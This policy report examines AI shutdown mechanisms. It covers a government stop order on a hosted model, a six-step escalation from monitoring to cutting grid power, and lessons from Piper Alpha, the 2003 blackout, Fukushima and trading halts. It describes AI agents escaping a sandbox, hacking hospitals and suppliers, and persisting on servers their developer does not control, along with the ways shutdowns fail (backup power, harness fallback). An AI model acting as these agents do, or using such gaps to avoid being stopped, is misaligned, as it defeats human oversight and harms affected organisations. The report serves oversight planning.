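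A government can therefore stop a hosted model quickly when the developer cooperates. But this order stopped the models completely only because Anthropic had no way to tell American users from others. If it had, it could have kept serving Americans. Britain's export powers have a similar limit, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. They are designed to keep risky technology from leaving the country, and would not directly stop a British company from using it at home. Ghaffary and Eastland write that the June order also raised doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model at all.

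### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

Officials would have a harder task if the developer refused to act or did not control the copy causing harm. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) arrange the possible responses in six increasingly drastic steps in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab.

| Step | Who controls it | What may prevent it |
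|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the agent voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a complete list of the credentials |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling or out of reach, and a court order takes time |
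| 5. Force other companies to cut the facility's network links | Internet carriers and exchanges, operator of the building | Officials must reach many companies, one missed link defeats the order, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the computers are outside US jurisdiction |

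Government is among those in control only at the last step. At later steps, the people in control know less about the AI system, and their actions affect more bystanders. A developer can shut down one model and leave its others running, but a utility that disconnects a colocation centre (a building where many companies rent space for their computers) cuts off all the tenants.

Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation centre. The agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. If the government ordered the developer to stop the agent, the developer could truthfully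 say it had no way to do so. The firm would probably earn too little to be covered by the AI Kill Switch Act.

The danger in the paper's scenario is moderate by design. In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore legal obstacles, but in a case like this one they would need clear authority before anybody disconnected a building.

### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if officials decided they had to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the US grid do not account for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for a computing facility whose activity could suddenly harm people thousands of miles away. A utility that acted on an official's phone call could face claims from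 every other tenant in the building.

The white paper therefore considers the courts the realistic route when companies will not act voluntarily. A judge could order the data-centre operator to take the fourth step, shutting down the facility, but the case might take too long for the emergency. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. California's plan for joint containment procedures, published three weeks later, partly meets that criticism.

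Officials would also need to know where the model is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one. AI services are also spread across data centres in many parts of the world, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026). Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, tells Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" but that a global one would be almost impossible. Officials could shorten the search by requiring cloud and colocation companies to keep a current record of which customers run large models and in which buildings.

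Cutting a data centre's grid connection may not stop its computers, because the equipment in many data centres switches to backup power automatically when it detects trouble on the grid. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. These are probably the two in Virginia described in a Wall Street Journal report, which alchristie quotes in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. About 70 data centres switched to their own power when a high-voltage line failed in July 2024, and about 40 did so when another line malfunctioned in February 2025. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave, to free up electricity for air conditioning, according to Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*.

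For a power cut to work, officials would also have to get someone to turn off the generators, or wait for the fuel to run out. The data-centre operator is best placed to turn them off but could just as easily turn off the servers, so in practice the sixth step depends on the same cooperation or court order as the fourth.

A sudden disconnection can also endanger the grid. Supply and demand have to balance, so in each Virginia event the grid operator, PJM, had to reduce supply quickly after losing less than 2,000 megawatts of demand. A PJM executive said that this caused concern but no emergency, and wondered what a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts would do. In May 2026, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the US wholesale grid, issued a high-level warning about data centres. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) explains that large data centres that disconnect abruptly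 could start a cascade of blackouts. Disconnecting one modest site at an agreed time would be much safer than cutting off a whole cluster without telling the grid operator.

Engineers could instead build a shutdown mechanism into the chips. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that each data-centre chip might stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" for chips in 2024, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But if the message service broke down, the safety measure would itself create a common-cause failure, stopping thousands of healthy systems together. An attacker who took over the service could do the same deliberately. A commentary in CyberScoop makes a similar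 objection to compulsory kill switches, citing the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device of 1993 that gave the government guaranteed access. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access a year later. A flawed shutdown channel would put the AI service itself at risk, which for a hospital could be worse than the Clipper Chip's risk to private messages.

### Who orders, what stops and on what showing

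In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

Several US institutions could fill the first role. The Commerce Department issued the June order, the AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to Homeland Security, and Colgan and colleagues expect the courts to matter most. Each can reach different companies. Commerce can restrict a developer's exports, Homeland Security could command the developers that the bill covers, and a judge could order a data centre to close. None of them clearly controls all six steps, and two of them might give conflicting instructions if one wanted a model stopped and another wanted it kept running so that investigators could trace an intrusion. Congress could reduce that risk by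 naming one official to issue orders and requiring the other agencies to support that official.

Officials also have to define what a stop order covers. "The model" could mean one version, a whole family, one customer's agents or every copy in existence. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its memory and tools. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that a harness can use another company's model if the first becomes unavailable. A careful hospital would want this backup for its appointments. But if the fault lay in the harness, an order to one developer would leave the faulty agent working with a different model, so officials would also need to name the deployer in the order.

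A stop order raises the question of how much evidence the government should have to show. Anthropic says the June letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the warning, and because the letter was private, outsiders had little basis for judging who was right. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) includes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has so much power over AI without a coherent standard for using it.

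A sensible standard would require more evidence for a broader order. For example, an official might suspend one account for an hour on a single credible report, but would need records from several affected organisations before shutting down a model for everyone.

### Six hours without the model

Suppose 40 hospitals, 10 banks and a grid operator all use the same hosted model. At noon, several of them report that it is altering records without permission. Officials can order the developer to switch it off for six hours. Engineers will restore a safe version within those six hours whether or not the model keeps running.

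Without the model, each hospital loses $50,000 an hour to overtime and postponed treatment, and each bank loses $300,000 an hour to failed payments. The grid operator forecasts demand less accurately, so it spends an extra $1 million an hour on reserve power. The stop therefore costs $6 million an hour, or $36 million in total.

In this invented example, officials put the chance that a suspected fault in a model is real at 50 per cent. If it is real, leaving the model on would cause $2 million of harm in the first hour, and stopping it would prevent all of that harm. The figures leave out injuries and deaths, which could result from either stopping the model or leaving it on.

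| How the harm grows if the fault is real | Harm over six hours | Expected harm at 50 per cent | When stopping is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every hour | $126 million | $63 million | If the chance of a real fault is above 29 per cent |
| Doubles every two hours | $34 million | $17 million | Never |
| Stays at $2 million an hour | $12 million | $6 million | Never |

Whether officials should stop the model depends on how fast the harm grows. If it doubles every hour, they should stop the model even when they think the alarm is probably false. If it doubles every two hours, they should leave the model on even when they are certain the fault is real, because stopping it would cost $36 million and prevent only $34 million of harm. If the alarm is equally likely to be real or false, stopping is cheaper only if the harm doubles in less than about 75 minutes. Officials would therefore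 learn more from an hourly count of newly affected organisations than from a long argument about whether the first reports were genuine.

Preparation can also make a stop order more worthwhile. If the hospitals, banks and grid operator had fallbacks that cut their losses by three-quarters, the stop would cost $9 million, and at even odds it would be worth ordering when harm doubled every two hours. An order is worth less if the government cannot reach every copy. If half the harm came from copies on servers the developer did not control, an order without those fallbacks would prevent an expected $31.5 million in harm and cost $36 million, even with harm doubling every hour.

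The June order gives some evidence of the harm a real shutdown causes. Sessions in progress on Fable 5 ended with an error, while new ones ran on another Anthropic model, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. A model that hospitals had used for two years would be much harder to replace overnight. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes a security executive who expects smaller companies to be more exposed, because larger ones can afford several models.

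Six hours may also be too short an estimate. The government lifted the June order on the 30th, after 18 days of restrictions and negotiations. At the rates in the example, an 18-day stop would cost about $2.6 billion, though the real figure would be lower because customers would find substitutes. Anthropic also planned to restore service in stages, with Fable 5 returning to its own platforms on 1 July and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as soon as possible after that, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*. A hospital that bought the model through one of those clouds could have waited longer than one that bought it directly.

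### Narrower orders

If all the harm in the example came from one bank's agents, officials could suspend only those agents at a cost of $1.8 million. Leaving them running would cost more, even if the harm never grew. Axios describes a commercial tool from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that already lets an operator choose whether to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

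To suspend one customer, a developer has to know which customer is behind each request, including requests that arrive through a reseller or a cloud platform. In June, the government tried to exclude people by nationality, which Anthropic could not check, so everyone lost access. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. A developer can apply such a list much more easily because it already has contracts and accounts with the organisations on it. Officials should therefore agree with developers in advance on the categories an order may use. They also need an emergency contact at each critical customer, so that a hospital, for example, hears about a suspension before it loses access.

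To revoke AI agents' credentials, a company needs an inventory of its agents, and each agent should have an identity separate from that of the employee who launched it, according to specialists in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. If ten agents share one nurse's login, nobody can block them without locking out the nurse. With separate identities, the company can use its cloud platform's existing controls to withdraw one agent's access. When the AI is part of business software, the contract should settle whether the vendor or the customer gives that instruction, a question IT Brew raises.

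Revocation does not undo what an agent has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, which may carry it out after the agent has stopped. A bank would need a way to find and hold pending instructions. The article also cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models. A company can do that quickly only if it has already mapped those links.

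An order to limit speed might cap the number of requests a model answers or actions an agent takes each minute. This works only if the traffic passes through a gateway that can enforce the cap. The hospitals could probably tolerate slower answers about appointments, but card payments might time out and start a cascade of failures. For the grid operator, a late answer could be worse than none. The developer should therefore agree with its customers beforehand on whose requests go first and how long a delay each customer should accept before switching to its fallback.

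### Testing an order

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most AI laboratories have ways to shut down their own systems, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). He left open how anyone would verify those methods. A written procedure or a demonstration on a server chosen by the developer is weak evidence.

A better test would use a harmless model that independent testers had placed on the developer's servers, on a commercial cloud and on machines rented by a customer. The developer would have its usual records but no special list of the copies. The responsible official would issue a real stop order at an hour that only the testers knew in advance, perhaps early on a Sunday. The testers would monitor the network traffic themselves, because a company's dashboard could show that everything had stopped while a forgotten copy was still running.

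Testers would measure how long the last copy of the AI system kept working after the order, how many pending actions still went through, and how many customers outside the order lost service. They would then time the restart. The regulator should set the pass marks beforehand, for example that every copy stops within an hour and no one outside the order loses service.

The legal steps should be timed too. Government lawyers could take a mock application to a retired judge, with the data-centre operator's lawyers opposing it, and record the hours from the first call to a signed order. The operator could then show, on a section of the building set aside for the test, that its staff can turn off the servers and the backup power. If the order took two days and the shutdown took ten minutes, Congress would know to work on speeding up the legal process.

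## Who decides during emergencies in other high-hazard sectors

A stop order needs someone with the authority to give it and someone able to carry it out. Other dangerous industries have worked out who those people are, often after an accident in which nobody was sure who had that role. A grid operator today can cut power to a suburb without asking anyone for permission. In 1988, the managers of several North Sea oil and gas platforms kept producing while a platform connected to theirs burned.

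### Piper Alpha and its neighbours

The Piper Alpha oil platform stood about 110 miles off Aberdeen, at the centre of a network of platforms joined by oil and gas pipelines. Occidental Petroleum ran Piper Alpha and a neighbouring platform, Claymore. Texaco ran another neighbour, Tartan, and Total ran a gas line that passed through the network. At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers.

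An operator in Piper Alpha's control room pressed the emergency stop button at once, without needing anyone's permission. This shut down his own platform, but the platforms connected to it kept producing. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarises Lord Cullen's public inquiry, the managers of those platforms knew that Piper Alpha was in trouble, though not how badly, and assumed that somebody would tell them to shut down if necessary. But the explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications, and the other platforms took between 30 and 60 minutes to shut down.

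Each manager was already legally in charge. British law had required a registered manager on every offshore installation since 1971, after an inquiry into an earlier rig collapse recommended an "unquestioned authority" on board. Yet the crews on Tartan and Claymore "did not believe they had the authority to shut off production", according to The Press and Journal, an Aberdeen newspaper. Nobody had trained the managers for an emergency on another platform, even one run by their own company, and the law did not make clear what they should do if a neighbouring platform caught fire.

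An earlier decision might not have saved Piper Alpha. The first gas pipeline burst at about 10:20 p.m. and two more followed at half-hour intervals, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin. The managers on Tartan and Claymore learned of the fire only shortly before the first burst, and releasing the pressure in the gas lines would have taken days. Stopping the oil would probably have helped more, because oil flowing back from the network may have fed the fire heating the gas lines. The case is therefore stronger evidence of how people behave when they doubt their authority than of how many lives a quicker decision would have saved.

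Lord Cullen left companies in charge of managing safety. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 1991), the energy secretary, John Wakeham, explained that a regulator could not take direct responsibility for this and that inspectors should step in only in exceptional cases. Each operator would submit a "safety case", a document showing that it had identified its major hazards, controlled them and provided a way to escape. The regulator would examine the document and test the results. This resembles the case for developers acting first, except that a developer doesn't have to satisfy a regulator before it starts a training run.

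US offshore rules adopted in 2013 address hesitation more directly. Companies must give everyone on a platform the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. They must also make clear who holds ultimate authority there at any time.

### The power cut that Ohio's operators did not order

Control-room staff on an electricity grid can deliberately disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, which engineers call "load shedding". They don't need those customers' consent, because the grid would fail while they waited for replies.

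On 14 August 2003, the staff of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had this power but did not use it. Their alarm software had stopped working at 2:14 p.m., and they did not realise. Over the next two hours they lost several high-voltage lines, three of which had sagged into trees. Neighbouring utilities rang with worrying readings, but the staff had no alarms to confirm them. Soon after 4:05 p.m. another line failed, and the blackout spread across the north-east within minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand.

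The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that, once the lines had started to fail, only load shedding might have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy would have had to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, about 2 per cent of the demand in the area that eventually lost power. By 3:46 p.m. it may have been too late. The staff would have had to cut power to much of two cities on a summer afternoon, when nothing on their screens suggested that a collapse was coming.

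Besides better software and tree trimming, the task force recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. It wanted these officials to state publicly that shedding load is not a sign of failure. It also wanted a single body to develop and enforce reliability rules, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reported. Congress provided for mandatory rules in 2005, and NERC now writes them.

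Under those rules, every part of the grid has a reliability coordinator, whose staff monitor many utilities and can order them to act, including by disconnecting customers. A utility must comply unless the order is physically impossible to carry out or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. Utilities must also have plans for manual load shedding that they can carry out in time, and must try to spare the circuits that serve critical customers.

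That last duty is difficult in practice. During a freeze in February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts to prevent a total collapse. Some of the cuts hit natural gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. The operator had clear authority and used it quickly, but the utilities did not know enough about such dependencies.

### Plant, company and prime minister at Fukushima

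Japan's nuclear emergency law made the prime minister head of the national response, while the power company TEPCO remained responsible for its reactors. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling of several reactors at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, had to deal with both TEPCO's head office and the office of Prime Minister Naoto Kan.

One of the two hardest decisions of the first day was whether to vent reactor 1. Pressure was building in its containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and workers could lower it only by releasing radioactive gas into the air. Just after midnight, Yoshida told staff to prepare to vent. TEPCO asked for the government's agreement and had it by about 1:30 a.m., but the venting did not succeed until about 2:30 p.m. Most of the delay came from the conditions. The plant had no power, so workers had to open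 valves by hand in the dark, in dangerous radiation, and they waited for nearby residents to leave first.

Kan's office could not see these difficulties and suspected that TEPCO was stalling. The industry minister issued a formal order to vent at 6:50 a.m., but it did not speed up the work because workers were already trying to vent. Kan then flew to the plant and spent most of an hour there. The investigation commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that his visit took up the time and attention of the plant's staff and confused the line of command.

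At 7:04 that evening, after a hydrogen explosion had damaged the equipment, workers began pumping seawater into reactor 1. Kan was still asking his advisers whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction. TEPCO's representative in Kan's office phoned Yoshida and told him to stop until the prime minister had approved, and head office agreed. Yoshida quietly told his staff to ignore the stop order he was about to give, then announced it over the video link to Tokyo. The pumping continued, and Kan gave his approval about half an hour later.

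Kan had not ordered the pause. TEPCO's representative inferred it from his questions, and the parliamentary commission found that head office had relayed the wishes of the prime minister's office when it should have been supporting the plant. Yoshida's disobedience kept the pumps running, though TEPCO later found that much of the water had probably leaked away before it reached the fuel. A system is bad if the right decision depends on a manager deceiving his head office, even if the manager is as determined as Yoshida.

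Japan changed the law in 2012 so that the prime minister's emergency powers no longer extend to technical judgements about reactor safety, which belong to a new nuclear regulator. In the US, plant staff may depart from the conditions of their licence in an emergency if public safety requires it immediately and they can see no adequate alternative within the rules. The departure needs approval from a licensed senior operator, but not from federal officials.

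### Landing every aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a command centre that routinely holds flights on the ground because of storms and equipment failures. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), controllers in Boston and New York halted traffic in their own regions soon after the second hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 9:03 a.m. At about 9:25 the command centre stopped take-offs across the country. When it learned some 20 minutes later that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport.

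It was Sliney's first day in the job and nobody had given such an order before, but about 4,500 aircraft landed safely. He was extending a familiar procedure, and he could reach every pilot because each aircraft was already in contact with a controller. The controllers could work out the landings themselves.

The FAA cleared the sky that morning using its own procedure, but it did much worse with a decision that required another organisation. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked the command centre whether anyone had requested military help with the hijacked United Flight 93. The command centre replied that more senior people had to make that decision and were working on it. Thirteen minutes later, FAA headquarters was still discussing whether to ask for fighters. When the aircraft crashed at 10:03, 27 minutes after Cleveland's question, headquarters had not made a request.

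Restarting flights took longer and involved more senior people. Airlines began flying again on 13 September, after the government introduced new security measures. Sliney, an operations manager, could order planes to land because that was the cautious choice, while resuming flights too early could have put passengers on another hijacked plane.

### Trading halts without a human decision

US stock exchanges use a fixed rule, not human judgment, to make the first decision, which is whether to halt trading. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. Because the rule is automatic, no official has to judge whether the fall is justified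 or can be lobbied to keep the market open.

The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded the following year that the halts had worked as intended. It is hard to prove that prices would have fallen further without them, since the same shares can't trade both with and without a halt on the same day.

Much shorter pauses can help too. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The fall did not trigger a market-wide halt under the rules of the time, but an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. Staff at the two US market regulators found that selling pressure eased and the contract's price then steadied. Many individual shares kept falling for some minutes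 because the pause covered only one market.

China had less success in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a fall of 5 per cent and a closure for the day after 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than 15 minutes of trading. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the next threshold locked them in, so the rule may have hastened the falls it was supposed to slow. The authorities suspended it on the night of the second closure.

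Power grids also respond automatically. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes relays that disconnect blocks of customers when frequency drops, to prevent a total collapse. Like the trading halts, these relays depend on a continuously updated measurement that everyone trusts.

### A named person for trouble that starts elsewhere

| Sector | Who can stop what | What the case showed |
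|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil | A platform manager can stop that platform | Managers waited for orders because the fire was on someone else's platform |
| Electricity | Control-room staff can disconnect customers; a reliability coordinator can order several utilities to do so | Staff whose alarms had failed did not know they needed to act |
| Nuclear power | Plant staff control the reactor; company and government have separate roles | Head office passed on an instruction that the prime minister had not given |
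| Aviation | The FAA's command centre can stop civil flights | A familiar power worked in minutes, but a request to another organisation stalled |
| Finance | A published rule halts trading in all shares | A halt needs no debate, but a badly chosen threshold can add to a panic |

In the sectors that coped best, someone had the authority to decide before the emergency began. A developer could copy this without any new law by naming, for every hour of the week, one person who may stop an evaluation or withdraw a model version. When OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing an internal service on 27 June, it was unclear who had the final say, and the test continued.

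Naming a person in charge is not enough, since each platform in the Piper Alpha disaster had a named manager. AI companies would also need to decide what that person does when the trouble starts at another company and no instructions arrive. For example, a hospital could decide that if its AI vendor does not answer within 15 minutes of a report of altered records, the duty manager suspends the AI agents' ability to change anything. Staff could still use the AI to look things up. The rule should stay that narrow because an ordinary cloud outage can also stop a vendor from answering. If a thousand customers then shut down everything, they would turn a minor fault into a multi-system incident.

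### Controls in one place and damage in another

A platform manager can feel the platform shake, but the people who can stop an AI system may be the last to see the harm it causes. In July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know they were inside Hugging Face. FirstEnergy's staff were in a similar position before the 2003 blackout. They controlled the switches, but the neighbouring utilities that telephoned them had better information.

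On the power grid, the reliability coordinator monitors the system continuously and has the authority to order action in an emergency. AI has no equivalent. The closest in the United States is the coordination group in the draft federal cyber plan, but it would assemble only after an incident had grown large and would not monitor AI systems continuously. The Super Intelligence Force is working on how laboratories report incidents, which is useful but does not settle who would act on a report that arrives overnight.

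The grid's arrangement would be difficult to copy in full for AI. Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnected grid, so everyone can detect an imbalance from a single measurement. No single measurement can show whether a model is working properly across a thousand different uses. Utilities have to register with NERC, so a coordinator knows which control room to call, but an AI developer may not even know which hospitals use its model. Competing AI companies also have more reason than utilities to hide their data from one another.

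A smaller version looks feasible. Developers, cloud providers and a few dozen operators of critical services could send reports to one desk that is staffed day and night and has authority to order brief, narrow measures. In the case of the bank whose fraud filter declines valid cards, the desk would receive the bank's report of a surge in declined payments and the rival network's report of a surge in traffic, perhaps ten minutes apart. It could then tell the bank to approve small payments by a simple rule and tell the rival to limit repeat attempts. Each company could refuse on safety or legal grounds, as a utility can, but would have to give its reasons immediately.

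Attackers would want to break into the desk or feed it false reports, and its staff would sometimes misread incidents. Those are good reasons to have it only gather and compare information at first, and to add powers only as its staff show they can interpret incidents correctly. Congress took a similar path with the grid, making reliability rules mandatory only after the 2003 blackout showed that voluntary ones were not enough.

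An automatic halt is one way to avoid the need for such a desk. It works well inside one company, where software can stop a run whenever its monitors fail. It is riskier across companies, partly because an attacker could trigger it easily. Pushing the S&P 500 down by 7 per cent to halt trading would take an enormous amount of money, but a few compromised accounts could file enough false reports to trigger a halt based on the number of reports.

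### Small stops and safe landings

Load shedding cuts power to blocks of customers, often in rotation, and shorter trading halts end automatically. Such limits make people more willing to act, and officials could keep an AI stop order similarly narrow and brief.

The time limit used for trading halts needs adapting for AI, however, because traders can use 15 minutes to reconsider, but a faulty model will still be faulty when it is switched back on. When an AI stop order reaches its time limit, the official should therefore have to either renew it with fresh evidence or let the developer restart a repaired version. This protects customers from losing service because an order was forgotten, without letting the faulty model restart automatically.

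Some systems are also dangerous to stop halfway. Fukushima's operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat and needed cooling for months. To ground the aircraft already in the air, Sliney had to give them somewhere to land. If somebody switches off an AI agent while it is moving 300 patients to new appointments, some patients may be left with no appointment because the agent has cancelled their old one but not yet booked a new one. The hospital needs a shutdown procedure in which the agent finishes or reverses the booking it is working on and passes the remaining names to a clerk.

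An agent that has broken into somebody else's network should not be allowed to finish its task, because that may mean finishing the attack. Operators therefore need an immediate stop for agents that may have exceeded their limits and an orderly shutdown for faulty tools that people depend on. They should decide beforehand which of their agents can safely be stopped immediately, since a responder under pressure will probably use whichever stop is easiest to reach.

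### Protection for the person who stops

An engineer who halts a popular model over a false alarm will cause visible disruption, but if the alarm was real and the halt worked, nobody may ever learn how bad the incident would have been. The engineer therefore has more to fear from stopping than from waiting. FirstEnergy's staff would have been in a similar position if they had blacked out Cleveland and prevented the larger collapse.

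The US and Canadian task force's recommendation would suit AI well. A developer could promise its staff, as US offshore companies must, that nobody will suffer for a stop made in good faith under a written procedure. Its customer contracts could say that such a stop is not a breach. Congress could go further and bar lawsuits over the interruption itself, provided the developer keeps its records and reports the stop promptly. Without those conditions, a company might call a shutdown a safety measure to escape an unprofitable contract.

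The protection should cover only the stop. FirstEnergy would still have been responsible for its overgrown trees if its staff had shed load in time. Similarly, the software company whose four hundred agents broke into eleven suppliers should still pay for the break-ins after it stops the agents. If a prompt stop removed that liability, the company would have less reason to keep its agents under control in the first place.

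People who have good reason to question an order also need protection. Yoshida had to pretend to obey, while a utility can openly refuse an instruction that would endanger people. An engineer who is ordered to stop a model that helps dispatch ambulances should be able to tell the official, without penalty, that the dispatchers need ten minutes to switch to their manual system. The official should have to answer immediately and should keep the final decision, since a developer might otherwise keep delaying the stop.

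## When to declare an emergency and whom to tell

A company can let whoever is on duty judge when to stop a system, or it can fix a trigger in advance. Judgement copes better with events nobody foresaw, but it is slow, and people under pressure find reasons to wait. OpenAI's on-call staff relied on judgement when they let the hacking test continue on 27 June. A rule that ends a test whenever agents get out of their sandbox would have stopped it that day.

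Fixed triggers can miss real incidents and raise false alarms. A trigger designed to detect stolen passwords would miss an update that swapped days and months in dates, while one sensitive enough to catch every stray agent would also go off when an engineer mistyped an address. If 500 companies each have a trigger that misfires once every two years, a central emergency desk will receive 250 false alarms a year, about five a week. With two real incidents a year, more than 99 per cent of the alarms will be false, and the desk's staff will soon stop responding quickly.

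The false alarms are tolerable if each one prompts only a small step, such as a phone call, but not if each one shuts down a model that a thousand companies use. Chatham House suggests that governments should define in advance a condition that automatically activates emergency powers, such as the power to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a system. Officials would still have to decide whether to use those powers, and courts could review what they did.

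### Four classes of nuclear emergency

US nuclear plants combine triggers and judgement in a similar way. At Three Mile Island in 1979, staff declared an emergency almost three hours after the accident began. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then introduced four standard emergency classes. For each class, a plant keeps a list of observable conditions, agreed beforehand, that require staff to declare it. A typical plant's triggers for losing electricity show how the classes rise:

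- *Unusual event*: the plant has had no power from the grid for 15 minutes and is relying on its own generators.
- *Alert*: for 15 minutes, only one source of power has been left for the safety equipment.
- *Site area emergency*: both the grid and the generators have been out for 15 minutes.
- *General emergency*: both are out, and staff do not expect to restore either before the fuel is in danger. The plant now advises local officials on whether people should shelter or leave.

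None of these points requires anyone outside the plant to have been harmed. The 15-minute conditions also prevent a declaration over a brief flicker.

Once the instruments show that the plant has crossed a threshold, staff have 15 minutes to declare the emergency. They may not use that time to try to avoid declaring by fixing the fault. After declaring, they have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. They must notify the federal regulator immediately afterwards, and no later than an hour after the declaration. Local officials are told first because they would have to close roads and move people.

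The person in charge may also declare any class of emergency on their own judgement, even if no listed condition applies. The triggers therefore set a minimum response, which staff can exceed but cannot reduce.

An AI developer could write a similar list, which might include an agent holding credentials that nobody gave it, monitors that have been off for ten minutes, or customers in three industries reporting the same fault within an hour. The last of these could have caught the faulty date update on its first morning. Reactor engineers have spent decades learning how a loss of power leads to damaged fuel, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI agents. A developer's first thresholds will probably be wrong, so it should expect to change them after each false alarm and each missed incident.

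### Grading by consequences

The US government grades cyber incidents by their consequences, not by the condition of the system. Matthews describes six levels. White (level zero) is for unconfirmed or insignificant incidents, green (one) is for those unlikely to have wider consequences, and yellow (two) is for those that could. At orange (three), officials expect a measurable effect on matters such as national security, public safety or the economy. Red (four) is for severe incidents, and black (five) is for imminent threats to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives. Under a 2016 presidential directive, incidents at orange or above count as significant, and federal agencies form their coordination group in response.

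A scale like this suits multi-system incidents because it works whatever the cause. A bad update and a foreign attack that close the same number of petrol stations get the same colour. But responders have to predict consequences. The choice between yellow and orange depends on whether they think wider harm is possible or expected, and two competent analysts could disagree about that for hours. Incidents that spread also start small, so an honest grader would probably have rated the July attack on Hugging Face green on its first morning. With a nuclear-style trigger, the agents' escape would itself set off the response.

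### Two proposals for AI incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Assessors work through them in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude the field, as it may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? Any of these means immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed.
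4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is needed. The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

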